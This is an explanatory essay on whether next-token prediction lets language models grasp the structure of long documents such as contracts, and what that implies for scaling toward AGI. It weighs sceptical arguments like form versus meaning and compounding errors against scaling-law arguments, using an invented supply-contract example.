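# Can pattern matching give language models a structural understanding of large documents, and what does the answer imply for scaling toward AGI?

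## How a language model reads a document, and what structure means

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time. People now give them whole contracts, novels and software projects, and researchers disagree about how much of such a document a model can grasp. Some hold that models match patterns in strings of words and never learn how a long text fits together, so building bigger models will not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most cognitive work. Others argue that predicting text well enough requires learning how it fits together, so building bigger models will be enough to reach AGI. Some engineers find the dispute somewhat irrelevant, because ordinary software around the model can keep track of the structure and give the model the pieces it needs.

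Much of the answer depends on what "pattern matching" and "structure" mean, and people use both terms in different ways. Distinguishing these meanings requires a rough understanding of how a language model works.

### From tokens to an answer

Before a model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts an English token at about three-quarters of a word. Other languages often need more tokens per word. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, for example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title.

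The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that might come next. In the textbook's example, "So long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with a probability of 0.44 and "the" with 0.33. To generate text, the software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence.

In pretraining, developers take billions of tokens of running text and have the model predict each one from those before it. They adjust the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token more probable. Jurafsky and Martin list three later stages: training on instructions paired with responses, training on comparisons between preferred and rejected responses, and reinforcement learning on problems with a clear right answer. The pretraining objective doesn't specify clauses, chapters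 or functions, so if a model comes to represent them, it does so because that helped it predict tokens.

Nearly all current models are transformers, networks built from stacked layers. Each token position starts as a vector (a list of numbers), which each layer revises in two steps. In the first, called attention, the network scores the current position and every earlier one for relevance, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes in information from those positions in proportion to their weights. The second step processes each position separately.

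Writing goes one token at a time, but reading does not. The recurrent networks that preceded transformers took in a text token by token, as Minneker (2026), in *Attention and the Transformer Architecture*, explains. A transformer processes all positions of a given document in parallel, layer by layer. If $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, then

$$h_i^{(\ell+1)} = F_\ell\left(h_1^{(\ell)}, \dots, h_i^{(\ell)}\right)$$

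where $F_\ell$ stands for the work of one layer. A position near the end can thus draw on intermediate results from earlier positions, and is not confined to the raw words there.

This is easy to get wrong. Wyeth (2025), in *My model of what is going on with LLMs*, argued that next-token training makes deliberation across tokens "essentially impossible". A commenter objected that the training signal flows back through attention, so it favours intermediate results at one position that help predictions a hundred tokens later. Wyeth, a theoretical computer scientist, conceded the point and corrected his post. A second commenter then kept him from overcorrecting. Every use of attention also moves up one layer, so the longest chain of dependent steps is as long as the stack is high, however long the document. (How much nesting a fixed stack can handle is a formal question of its own.)

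Chain of thought loosens that limit. When a model writes intermediate reasoning before its answer, each token it writes goes back into the first layer as input to the next pass. Users of reasoning models may never see this text.

Information also flows only from earlier text to later text, so the vectors at clause 14 of a contract cannot reflect an amendment printed a hundred pages later. The model has to reconcile the two when it reaches the amendment or afterward, perhaps while processing the question or in its written reasoning.

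All of this takes place within the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation page for one of its 2026 models, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 (close to 700,000 English words) can be input. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages and lists several models with windows of a million tokens. These windows are now large enough to hold a single contract.

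### What holds a document together

Suppose a factory buys pumps under a supply contract of two hundred pages. A haulier that the Buyer hired drops a crate at the Buyer's gate, before anyone has signed for it. Who is liable? Four passages matter, and they sit far apart:

- Clause 2, on page 3: "Delivery Loss" means any damage to the goods before the Buyer signs for them.
- Clause 9, on page 60: the Supplier is liable for every Delivery Loss, except where clause 14 applies.
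- Clause 14, on page 95: the Supplier is not liable for a Delivery Loss that the Buyer's own carrier causes.
- The First Amendment, on page 190: the parties replace clause 14 with "The Supplier is not liable for a Delivery Loss that a flood causes."

The accident counts as a Delivery Loss under clause 2, although in everyday speech the goods had arrived. Clause 9 makes the Supplier liable for such losses, subject to clause 14. The Supplier would have escaped liability under the old clause 14 because the Buyer chose the haulier, but the amendment replaced that exception with one for floods. There was no flood, so the Supplier is liable. No single sentence in the contract states this answer, and a reader who misses the amendment gets the opposite one.

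The contract is invented, but relations like these are common in real contracts. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes amendments as a way for parties to adjust responsibilities without signing a new contract. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), which tests how well models spot discrepancies planted in contracts, includes guidance to confirm that an altered clause conflicts with specific text elsewhere in the document.

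The most visible kind of structure is the section tree. *Robust Hierarchical Structures for Agentic Document Analysis* (Ma, Lin and Parameswaran, 2026) defines it as a tree with one node per heading, in reading order, where each heading's text runs until the next heading that is not beneath it. Their example is a question about Walmart's overall operating income, asked of its 170-page annual report. A keyword search can return two similar passages, one from the consolidated statements and one about the U.S. segment alone, and a reader can tell which is which only from the headings above them. Ma and colleagues add that language models typically treat such documents as plain text. The font sizes and centring that show a person the tree may be lost before the text reaches the model.

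Other relations link text in different branches of the tree. Definitions and exceptions each have a scope. The definition in clause 2 governs every capitalised "Delivery Loss" for two hundred pages, while the exception in clause 14 applies only to clause 9. A cross-reference points to whatever text currently carries the number it cites, so the amendment changes the effect of clause 9 without changing its wording. On a smaller scale, different phrases can refer to the same person, as "Victoria Chen", "her" and "the 38-year-old" do in a sentence from Jurafsky and Martin.

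Rhetorical relations also link passages. One may give evidence for another, explain it, or concede something against it, often with no word to mark the link. In "The pump failed. Someone had stored the seal in sunlight", a reader takes the second sentence to give the cause of the failure. Plots depend on time and on what characters know. A letter that turns up in chapter 30 can change what a remark in chapter 2 meant, after the characters have acted on what they knew. In software, a function in one file calls a function in another, and changing what the second returns can break every caller. Running the code can expose the break, but a contract can't be tested this way.

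### Three senses of "pattern matching"

In its plainest sense, pattern matching is verbatim recall, in which the model reproduces text from its training data. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats memorisation as a limiting case that falls short of understanding, because what the system has to store grows with the size of the dataset rather than the complexity of the rule behind the data. Recall clearly doesn't involve a grasp of the document's structure. A model that had memorised a public template for the pump contract would answer from the template's clause 14, even if the parties had since replaced that clause.

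People also use "pattern matching" to mean local word statistics. N-gram models, the simplest language models, count how often words follow one another in short runs. Such a model might complete "the Supplier is" with "not liable" because those words often come next in liability clauses. This kind of pattern matching also excludes any structure longer than the run. If the model uses only five words at a time, the amendment on page 190 cannot affect an answer written after page 200.

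A pattern can also be an abstract template with slots. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) borrow from linguistics the idea that a language consists of patterns on a scale from specific to general. The scale runs from fixed idioms such as "kick the bucket", through phrases with a gap, such as "to jog ___ memory", to bare frames like subject–verb–object–object, which fits "Lisa bought Mary a book" and many other sentences. It extends easily to a pattern like "the parties replace clause X with Y, so wherever another clause mentions X, apply Y". A system that matched that pattern, filling the slots from the document, would be doing what a lawyer does with the pump contract, so calling it pattern matching would be accurate but would not be a criticism.

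An experiment by Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas illustrates how abstract the patterns in current models can get. They took a passage about federal law overriding state law and replaced most of its content words with random nonsense, leaving word order, small grammatical words and endings such as "-ed". Gemini 2.5 Pro turned the result back into a passage about federal law prevailing over conflicting state law, including a dispute about product labels. The original might have been in the training data, but no model they tried recovered its specific example, hearing aids, which suggests that the models reconstructed the passage rather than recalled it. To avoid text the model might have been trained on, they repeated the exercise with a sports item on the day it appeared. The model identified the subject as American football and recovered "88 receptions for 884 yards" and a one-year deal for $12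 million.

It also turned "seven years of relative mediocrity" into seasons of "steady growth", so the writer's warning about the player no longer made sense. It preserved the topic and sentence frames better than the argument. These are a few showcase examples on short passages, so they are weak evidence of how a model handles two hundred pages. But they are very hard to explain by recall or by counts of neighbouring words.

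In the abstract sense of "pattern", saying that a model is only pattern matching doesn't rule anything out. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) points out that once patterns at any level of abstraction count, nobody can show that a model's training data contained no comparable pattern.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, define pattern matching more narrowly, so that a given system can fail to meet the definition. Suppose each input has three tokens and the answer is $f_2(f_1(x_1, x_2), x_3)$, where $f_1$ turns the first two tokens into a hidden intermediate value and $f_2$ combines that value with the third. If two different opening pairs always give the same answer when the training data shows them with the same third token, and this happens at least $k$ times, a learner has evidence that the pairs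 are interchangeable. It can then swap one for the other in an input it has not seen. Pattern matching is generalisation by such swaps, and its "coverage" is every input that a chain of swaps connects to a training example.

Researchers trained small transformers from scratch on tables of random values with 50 possible tokens. Accuracy on cases inside the coverage rose faster when there was more supporting evidence. Accuracy on cases outside it stayed at chance, about one in fifty, however long training went on.

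The coverage limit applies to one mechanism, because the random tables were there to remove every other route to an answer. Chang and colleagues name two such routes: exploiting a general property of an operation, such as order making no difference, and reusing one operation in several places. Contracts often reuse operations. "Replace", for example, does the same thing to clause 14 as to clause 40. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained language models get beyond the limit.

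### Structural understanding as behaviour

As a working definition, a model has structural understanding of a document if it answers correctly *because of* how the document's parts relate, and changes its answer when only those relations change. This definition concerns behaviour, so it does not depend on the mechanism involved and leaves open whether the model is conscious. Someone who thinks real understanding requires consciousness can accept every result stated in these terms and reserve the word "understanding" for something else.

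Theories of structured thought often require role-filler independence, meaning that a relation such as "north of" should work the same way whatever it relates. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) tested 142 people and 46 language models on everyday problems of this kind. The people got 71 per cent right, while DeepSeek-R1 got 90 per cent and GPT-5.2 got 87. People did better when asked whether a city is still north of someone who has turned around than when asked the same question about a painting. They could say that soup on the stove gets warmer when Ali turns the stove on, but often went wrong when the soup was on the table. People in a second group tended to repeat their errors when they met the same problem again, and would even justify them. A standard that allowed no influence of content would therefore disqualify most human readers, so structural understanding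 should be treated as a matter of degree. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* also allows that one system may combine pockets of memorisation with real understanding.

The definition needs the word "because", since a reader can reach the right answer without using the relations. In the pump contract, the correct answer is the Supplier, but someone who stopped reading at clause 9 would also say so, as would someone with a hunch that suppliers usually pay. If one digit changes, so that the amendment replaces clause 15 and the old clause 14 stays in force, the Supplier is no longer liable, even though almost every word is the same. If instead clause 2 changes, so that a Delivery Loss can only happen before the goods reach the Buyer's gate, clause 9 no longer covers the accident. Renaming the parties or turning the pumps into turbines should make no difference. A reader who works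 from the relations will follow each of these edits, while one who goes by how supply contracts usually run will keep answering "the Supplier".

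## The case that token prediction gives patterns without structure

People who doubt that language models can grasp a long document disagree about much else. Some are linguists whose objections concern meaning. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, favors learning by prediction but objects to predicting one token at a time. Few of these critics would accept every premise below, but the premises make a stronger case together than any one does alone.

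1. Pretraining shows a model only the *form* of language, the marks on the page, and nothing can learn meaning from form alone. This is the argument of Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*.
2. Many different rules can produce the same text, so a model can fit the text without finding the rule behind it. The essayist Rohit Krishnan makes this claim in Strange Loop Canon's *Epicycles All The Way Down*.
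3. A model works sequentially, one token at a time, so it never takes in a document as a whole. Pedersen, in *Popping the AGI Bubble*, holds this, and Stal, in *On the limits of large language models*, has a version about one-way processing.
4. Each token a model writes may be an error that it can't take back, so long outputs almost always go wrong. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a Harvard lecture, gives the formula.
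5. The links that matter most in a large document are often peculiar to it. Training can't have supplied them, and models cope badly when many of them pile up in the context window. This argument circulates on AI forums.
6. More parameters and data improve the patterns without adding a different kind of ability. Stal and LeCun both hold this.

The conclusion is that scaling up token prediction will never give structural understanding of a large document, and so will not lead to AGI.

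The argument doesn't need all six premises. It can rest either on the claim that a model can't learn the rules behind text or on the claim that errors ruin every long output. But every version needs the claim about scale, since otherwise a bigger model might not have the problem.

### From form to meaning

Bender and Koller define form as anything observable in language, such as marks, pixels or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation $M \subseteq E \times I$, a set of pairs $(e, i)$ in which $e$ is an expression and $i$ is a communicative intent that someone can use $e$ to convey. Understanding means recovering $i$ from $e$. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. A system trained on text alone receives expressions but none of the intents, and adding more text doesn't help.

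They illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict one speaker's replies, then cuts the line and takes that speaker's place. It handles small talk well. When the other speaker sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", and she accepts this because she reads meaning into it. But when a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" to actual bears or sticks.

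A less fanciful version replaces the octopus with a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, but no compiled programs or sample inputs and outputs. Someone then asks the model to run a program. Bender and Koller agree that this test is unfair. Their point is that it is unfair because nothing in the training data shows what running a program does.

This argument is narrower than people often assume, because its proponents define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings. They accept that real code on GitHub includes unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, and that a learner equipped to interpret those tests would have partial grounding. Developers now follow pretraining with other stages, some of which score answers as right or wrong, so the premise describes pretraining better than the finished product.

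It also leaves most document structure alone. Bender and Koller say that syntax, and even "deep syntax" such as graphs of semantic dependencies, could perhaps be learned from form. In the pump contract, the questions of which text now carries the number 14 and which uses of "Delivery Loss" fall under clause 2 are about how one piece of text relates to another. A reader with no idea what a pump or a flood was could still work out that the Supplier pays unless the cause was something called a flood. A model could therefore have structural understanding, in the behavioural sense, of a document whose subject it knew nothing about. (Some relations lean harder on the world. To see sunlight as the cause of the pump's failure, a reader has to know what sunlight does to seals.)

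Part of Bender and Koller's argument does predict behaviour. They conclude that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many exchanges to keep up, because people keep forming new intents. That follows only if the octopus stores whole exchanges. A template with slots covers infinitely many cases, and Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas found models using fairly abstract templates. Other parts of the argument don't predict behaviour. Bender and Koller write that high enough accuracy from translation systems that learn from unpaired text in two languages would seem to contradict their conclusion, but then suggest it would show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. A thesis compatible with that result is mostly about the word "meaning", so benchmark scores won't settle it.

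In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) extended the argument to longer texts. They granted that transformers, unlike n-gram models, write prose that seems coherent over whole paragraphs. But they argued that readers assume a writer with beliefs and intentions and supply the connections themselves, while the model is "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms". This is a fair warning about free-form prose, where a generous reader can find a link that isn't there. It has much less force when the question has a checkable answer, such as who is liable under the pump contract, because "the Buyer is liable" is wrong however generously it is read.

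### Fitting the text without finding the rule

Krishnan points out that infinitely many programs would print any given finite text, so a learner can't tell from the text alone which one produced it. He also relies on Gold's theorem from learning theory. Roughly, a learner that sees only positive examples isn't guaranteed to settle on the true rule if the class of possible rules is rich enough. The theorem applies to children too, so it can't show that models fail where people succeed. It does mean that what a learner infers depends heavily on its biases and on what the data contains.

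A language model might learn either of two rules for reading supply contracts. The first is "a supplier escapes liability when the buyer's carrier did the damage", and the second is "apply whatever text now appears under the number that the clause cites". Both rules predict the same words in contracts with standard terms and no amendments, so only documents where their predictions differ can push a model towards the second. How many such documents the training data contains is an empirical question that a theorem can't answer.

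Krishnan's evidence in Strange Loop Canon comes from small transformers he trained on cellular automata (rows of cells that update by a simple local rule) and on sums of simple waves, and from the trouble models had with Conway's Game of Life. He also cites a study in which models predicted the orbits of planets without arriving at the law of gravity. His title refers to Ptolemy's followers, who also predicted the planets' motions, by adding circles to circles. He notes in a footnote that the orbit study shows what a network failed to learn from ordinary next-token training, not that the network couldn't represent the law.

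He also concedes that models do learn the underlying principles of some things when the data is varied enough, and that written reasoning helps because it lets them search among candidate rules and discard bad ones. But he argues that the process isn't robust. The premise then becomes a question of how often models find the rule, which researchers can test by altering problems so that the rule and the familiar pattern give different answers.

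Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thinks current tests of AI are inadequate. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she describes AI as an "alien intelligence" that works through non-human cognitive mechanisms, and suggests borrowing methods from psychologists who study babies and animals. As a warning, she cites a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. Her position supports a weaker conclusion than the sceptical one. If a model reaches answers by unfamiliar means, its successes don't guarantee that it has the abilities a person would need to achieve them, but those successes might still depend on the right relations in the document.

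In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Kelly takes a middle position. He borrows the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the representations and procedures it uses to solve it, and the physical machinery that carries them out. In these terms, "pattern matching" describes the problem that training sets but not the procedures that training produces. Kelly compares it to calling a river gravity acting on water, which is true but does not explain the shape of the valley. He thinks studies of trained networks have found far more internal organisation than the phrase suggests.

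He thinks models lose the tie between a claim and its evidence. Training compresses a huge body of text, which preserves recurring patterns but not the link from a particular statement to the source that supported it. A model can therefore produce something that looks like a citation when no source supports it, and better prediction won't restore the link. This seems right about what a model recalls from training. It is less worrying for a contract in the context window, because attention can still draw on the words of clause 14 and a lawyer can check them. The danger is that the model confuses the contract with its training data and cites clause 14 of some standard form instead.

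### What "sequentially" leaves out

Pedersen writes that models must turn everything into word sequences and can't think about a problem abstractly before committing to text. This is wrong about reading, since transformers read in parallel, and only half right about writing. A model does emit one token at a time, but the computation behind each token can involve things it will write much later. Kelly cites an analysis in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, planned before writing lines of poetry.

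Until a commenter corrected him, Wyeth thought the network did all its work from scratch at each position, with attention "just sort of glancing back" at earlier tokens. He called the idea he gave up "a fairly load-bearing part of my model". For the pump contract, the correction means the network can form something like "liable, subject to clause 14" while processing clause 9, then use that result directly when it processes the amendment.

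Even with that correction, the number of layers still limits how many steps a model can compute in sequence, with each step depending on the last. LeCun's slides describe this limit as a constant number of computational steps between input and output. Stal says that information flows one way through the layers, without the feedback loops of human thought. Both descriptions are accurate for a single pass, but a model that writes out its reasoning gets many passes.

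Wyeth kept one part of his scepticism. He still doubted that long written reasoning would work, because it requires choosing tokens for their use in later thinking, and he suspected that nobody knew how to train that well. When asked what would change his mind, he agreed that it would be enough for a model to be the main contributor to a correct and reasonably novel paper in pure mathematics or theoretical physics. By August 2026, AI-assisted breakthroughs in mathematics were a topic in Mitchell's interview with Quanta Magazine. A mathematical proof is a long chain of dependent steps, so the sequential premise looks weaker the more of a proof a model supplies, although a proof differs from a two-hundred-page contract.

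Another objection concerns the order in which models learn. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) lists, among related criticisms, the claim that a model cannot learn some tokens from left to right because the information that explains them comes later. For example, the opening of a detective novel depends on who did it, but a model predicting page 1 has not reached the last chapter. The paper also mentions models that learned "A equals B" in training but could not infer "B equals A". This objection is about how well training teaches structure, so it would apply even if the network could represent any structure.

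### Compounding errors

LeCun's argument is the only one of the six with a formula. Let $e$ be the probability that a token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. Then a token is safe with probability $1-e$. If every token carries the same risk, and the risks are independent, a text of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n \approx \exp(-en).$$

If the model gets 999 tokens in every 1,000 right, so $e = 0.001$, and writes 10,000 tokens (about 7,500 English words), its chance of success is $P = 0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.000045$, or about one in 22,000. Training can make $e$ smaller, but a 90 per cent chance of success at this length requires an $e$ of about one in 95,000, and for a text ten times longer $e$ must be ten times smaller still. LeCun calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" in his slide.

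The algebra of the exponential error-compounding argument is correct. Miranda (2026) notes in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the argument assumes errors are equally likely at every position, independent of one another, and impossible to recover from.

Independence turns out to matter less than one might expect. Let $e_t$ be the probability that token $t$ is the first to go wrong, given that everything before it was right. Then

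$$P(\text{correct}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}(1-e_t)$$

holds exactly, however the errors depend on each other. The exponential collapse comes from assuming that $e_t$ stays level as correct text accumulates. If it falls fast enough for the sum of all the $e_t$ to stay finite, $P$ settles above zero at any length. Dependence does affect what happens *after* a first mistake. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) points out that a model learns from human text but must continue its own, so one error can push it into unfamiliar territory and cause more. Total error then grows somewhere between in proportion to the length and in proportion to its square. A bad text gets worse, but the chance of avoiding the first mistake is the same.

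There are reasons to think the risk is uneven. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite a measurement that only about 9 per cent of tokens in natural text depend much on distant context. They give these $k$ key tokens their own error rate:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k (1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}.$$

Distinguishing key tokens from the rest is not enough to make a long text likely to be correct. If 9 per cent of 10,000 tokens are key tokens, and each of those 900 goes wrong 1 per cent of the time while the others never do, the chance of a correct text is still only about 0.01 per cent. A reasonable chance of success depends on the further hypothesis that the number of key tokens, $k$, grows more slowly than the length of the text, $n$. If $k$ were the square root of $n$, there would be 100 key tokens and the chance would be 37 per cent.

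Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that even a book-length argument needs only a bounded number of critical decisions. That may be true of some arguments, but it seems doubtful for contracts and code, where doubling the number of clauses or functions can easily double the number of references to get right. They describe their model as a synthesis and note that no one has yet measured the key-token count and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

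LeCun's argument is weakest on recovery from errors. His definition of $e$ makes every error fatal because it counts only departures from the set of correct answers, so the argument depends on what that set includes. Suppose a model writes that the Supplier escapes under clause 14, then notices the amendment and corrects itself. If the whole response counts as a correct answer, the initial mistake was never a departure. *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a forum reply, argues that in step-by-step reasoning the chance of ending up wrong can rise partway through and then fall. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) still assumes that a model can't roll back an early error. This is true in plain generation, but the model can retract the error in a later sentence.

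Miranda proposes a two-state alternative, in which the text is either on track or off it. If the text leaves the track with probability $e$ per token and returns with probability $r$ per token, it is on track a fraction $r/(e+r)$ of the time in the long run. With $e$ still at 0.001 and $r = 0.01$, a mistake lasts a hundred tokens on average, and the text has a 91 per cent chance of being on track at both token 10,000 and token 100,000.

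This measures whether the text is right in the end, even if it contained errors along the way, which LeCun's formula counts as failure. For a program that someone will test and revise, the final result is usually what matters. Miranda proposes testing which curve better fits models paired with a strict checker such as Lean, software that verifies mathematical proofs. The recovery rate matters most, and it surely varies by document. A compiler catches many errors in code, but contracts have no comparable check, so the model has to detect its own errors. Taking a majority vote over several attempts helps when the attempts fail in different places, but it can't correct the error if they all miss the same contract amendment.

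### Tangled documents, and more scale

The forum argument about layered complexity is the most relevant to large documents. A company or an old codebase builds up hundreds of interdependent ideas that appear nowhere on the internet, so a model has to get them all from its context window. If the argument is right, a model will struggle more as these ideas multiply, however good it becomes at self-contained problems. The difficulty would come from the number of such ideas rather than the length of the task, so a model may do well on a long job that a capable stranger could take over after a short briefing. A person starts out slower than a model but can keep learning an unfamiliar system for months.

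This would explain why a model might win programming contests but still struggle with a particular firm's code. It also leads to a prediction that could easily prove false, which is a strength. Critics of this view can reply that better memory, or software that feeds the model the right pieces, would solve the problem. Sceptics about language models can answer that choosing the right pieces already requires understanding how they fit together.

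Stal argues that a larger model and more data address quantity, but that recognising patterns differs from understanding in kind. As stated, this premise assumes what the other five are meant to establish. Krishnan says that scale might solve the problem but probably won't be enough. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun still dismissed the industry's bet that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence. Yet in a conversation published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he said the hope behind self-supervised learning, which includes pretraining, is that a system trained to predict "can understand the underlying structure of what it is trained on". So he and the believers in scale share the premise that prediction can lead to structural understanding, but disagree about whether text, predicted token by token, is the right thing to train on.

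Most of the case therefore depends on empirical questions: how often models find the rule behind a text, how quickly $e_t$ falls, how reliably models recover from mistakes, how well they perform as a document's internal links multiply, and whether any of this improves with scale. The exceptions are whether form can carry meaning, which is largely a conceptual question, and the fixed depth of a single pass, which is a fact of design.

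## The case that scale is enough

Believers in scale mostly accept the sceptics' description of pretraining and draw the opposite conclusion from it. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A model that uses a document's structure is less surprised by some of the tokens that follow.
2. Training pushes a model towards anything that lowers its surprise, whether or not anyone thought to ask for it.
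3. Average surprise falls predictably as developers add parameters, data and computation.
4. Models pick up spelling, grammar and common facts first, so later gains have to come from rarer and longer-range regularities.
5. People write about nearly everything they think about, so a model that had learned all the regularities in text would have the abilities AGI requires.

If all five premises hold, scaling leads to structural understanding of long documents and eventually to AGI. People who say this may mean the strong claim, that more pretraining is enough by itself, or a weaker one, that it is enough when combined with reinforcement learning and more computation when the model answers. The five premises are an argument for the strong claim, and the weaker one could be true even if some of them fail.

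### Predicting the last page

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known example in a conversation with NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) dates the conversation to the day after GPT-4's launch. In the example, a model reads a detective novel full of characters, clues and false trails. On the last page the detective gathers everyone and announces who did it, and the model has to predict the name. A model that can do this reliably must have followed the plot. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he claims more generally that a network which compresses text really well learns "some representation of the process that produced the text".

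To see what training rewards here, let $p$ be the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Its surprise at that token is $-\log_2 p$ bits, and pretraining minimises the average, called the loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

With eight equally likely suspects, identifying the culprit takes 3 bits of information. Detective novels are a slightly unfortunate example, though, because the classical ones follow a very consistent pattern, as *Modeling Fair Play in Detective Stories* (2025) notes. If a reader who knows the genre can narrow the eight suspects to two without looking at any clues, only 1 bit remains to be gained from following the plot.

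Suppose a judgment quotes the whole pump contract, describes the dropped crate and ends with "The party liable is the". A model that expects the usual exception for the buyer's own carrier might give "Supplier" a probability of 0.1, a loss of 3.3 bits. A model that applies the amendment might give it 0.95, a loss of 0.07 bits. Training favours lower loss, so it would favour the second model without anyone having to tell that model about amendments.

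More generally, let $C$ be the cues a model already uses and $R$ a relation it could also use. An ideal predictor that adds $R$ saves on average

$$I(x_t; R \mid C) = H(x_t \mid C) - H(x_t \mid C, R)$$

bits, where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains. The saving is never negative, which is the sound part of the first premise. But it is zero wherever cheaper cues already settle the next token.

A thought experiment that circulates on AI forums supports the second premise. A hundred thousand chimpanzees guess the next word of human texts, the best 1 per cent breed, and this repeats for a trillion years. Early generations do well by often guessing "the". Later ones can complete "the Eiffel Tower is in", and much later ones may need something like reasoning, since by then nothing simpler improves their guesses. The narrowness of the test doesn't limit which abilities it can select for. Selection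 for reproduction, for example, produced animals that do mathematics. This seems right, but the argument relies heavily on the trillion years. Developers have a finite amount of text, and a model will only learn what helps it predict that text.

### How much structure pays

The weak point is that very few tokens are like the last word of that judgment. Suppose document-level structure matters at one token in 10,000 and saves 5 bits there. The loss then falls by

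$$\frac{5}{10{,}000} = 0.0005 \text{ bits per token}.$$

This is tiny, and a model with limited capacity has many better-paid things to learn.

Measurements support the view that most next-token predictions depend only on nearby text. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models longer and longer stretches of the preceding text until they confidently predicted the real next token. Even in documents of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens, 75 to 80 per cent of the predictions needed at most the last 96 tokens. However, they counted only tokens that the model predicted correctly with the full text, so the sample excludes any that it got wrong because it failed to use the document's structure.

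*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked for tokens that need distant text in 10,000 government reports, each cut to about 32,000 tokens. It compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's predictions from the full text with its predictions from a local chunk of 4,096 tokens. For 1.42 per cent of tokens, the full text made the correct token more than seven times as probable and gave it a reasonably high probability. Reports contained between 6 and 7,127 such tokens. Averaged over all tokens, the gain on these alone improves prediction by at least 0.04 bits per token, about eighty times the invented figure above. But many of them are probably names and numbers from earlier pages, which a model can copy without knowing how the report fits together. Nobody seems to have measured the share that depends on scope, exceptions or amendments.

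Believers in scale can reasonably reply that even a small share of a huge training set contains many tokens. Developers trained one small Llama model on up to 9 trillion tokens, and one in 10,000 of those is 900 million. Each of these rare tokens also affects training more than an ordinary token does, because the model predicts it less well. A token's effect on the model's score for the right answer is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that answer. A token the model already predicts correctly with 99 per cent confidence therefore has almost no effect, while a badly missed one has nearly the maximum effect. The skill of applying a replacement also helps a model predict statutes and software patches as well as contracts.

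But models trade accuracy on one kind of prediction for accuracy on another. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that modest-sized models trained on stretches of only 8 tokens beat their largest models trained on 1,024-token stretches at predicting the first tokens of a text, because the smaller models could devote all their capacity to those positions. So the size of the reward matters, and it is an open question whether a reward this small is enough for a model of any given scale to devote capacity to earning it.

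### What a smooth loss curve predicts

The third premise rests on scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the losses of many training runs. Kaplan and colleagues found that when data and computation are plentiful, loss depends on the number of parameters $N$ as

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076},$$

where $N_c$ is a fitted constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Some of their trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, although they said they had no solid theory of why.

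Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted a formula with a floor, where $D$ is the number of training tokens:

$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

The loss here is in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). The first term estimates how unpredictable the text would be even to a perfect predictor. The second is the loss added because the model is finite, and the third is the loss added because its training data is finite. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using extra computation mostly for bigger models, but this fit implied that parameters and data should be increased about equally. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of computation as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on a set of exam-style questions,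 compared with Gopher's 60.0.

For a model of Chinchilla's size, the formula gives a loss of 1.94 nats, or 2.8 bits. Learning the whole structural skill in the example would lower the loss by 0.0005 bits, about as much as making the model 1.2 per cent larger. Nobody could tell from the loss curve whether the model had learned it.

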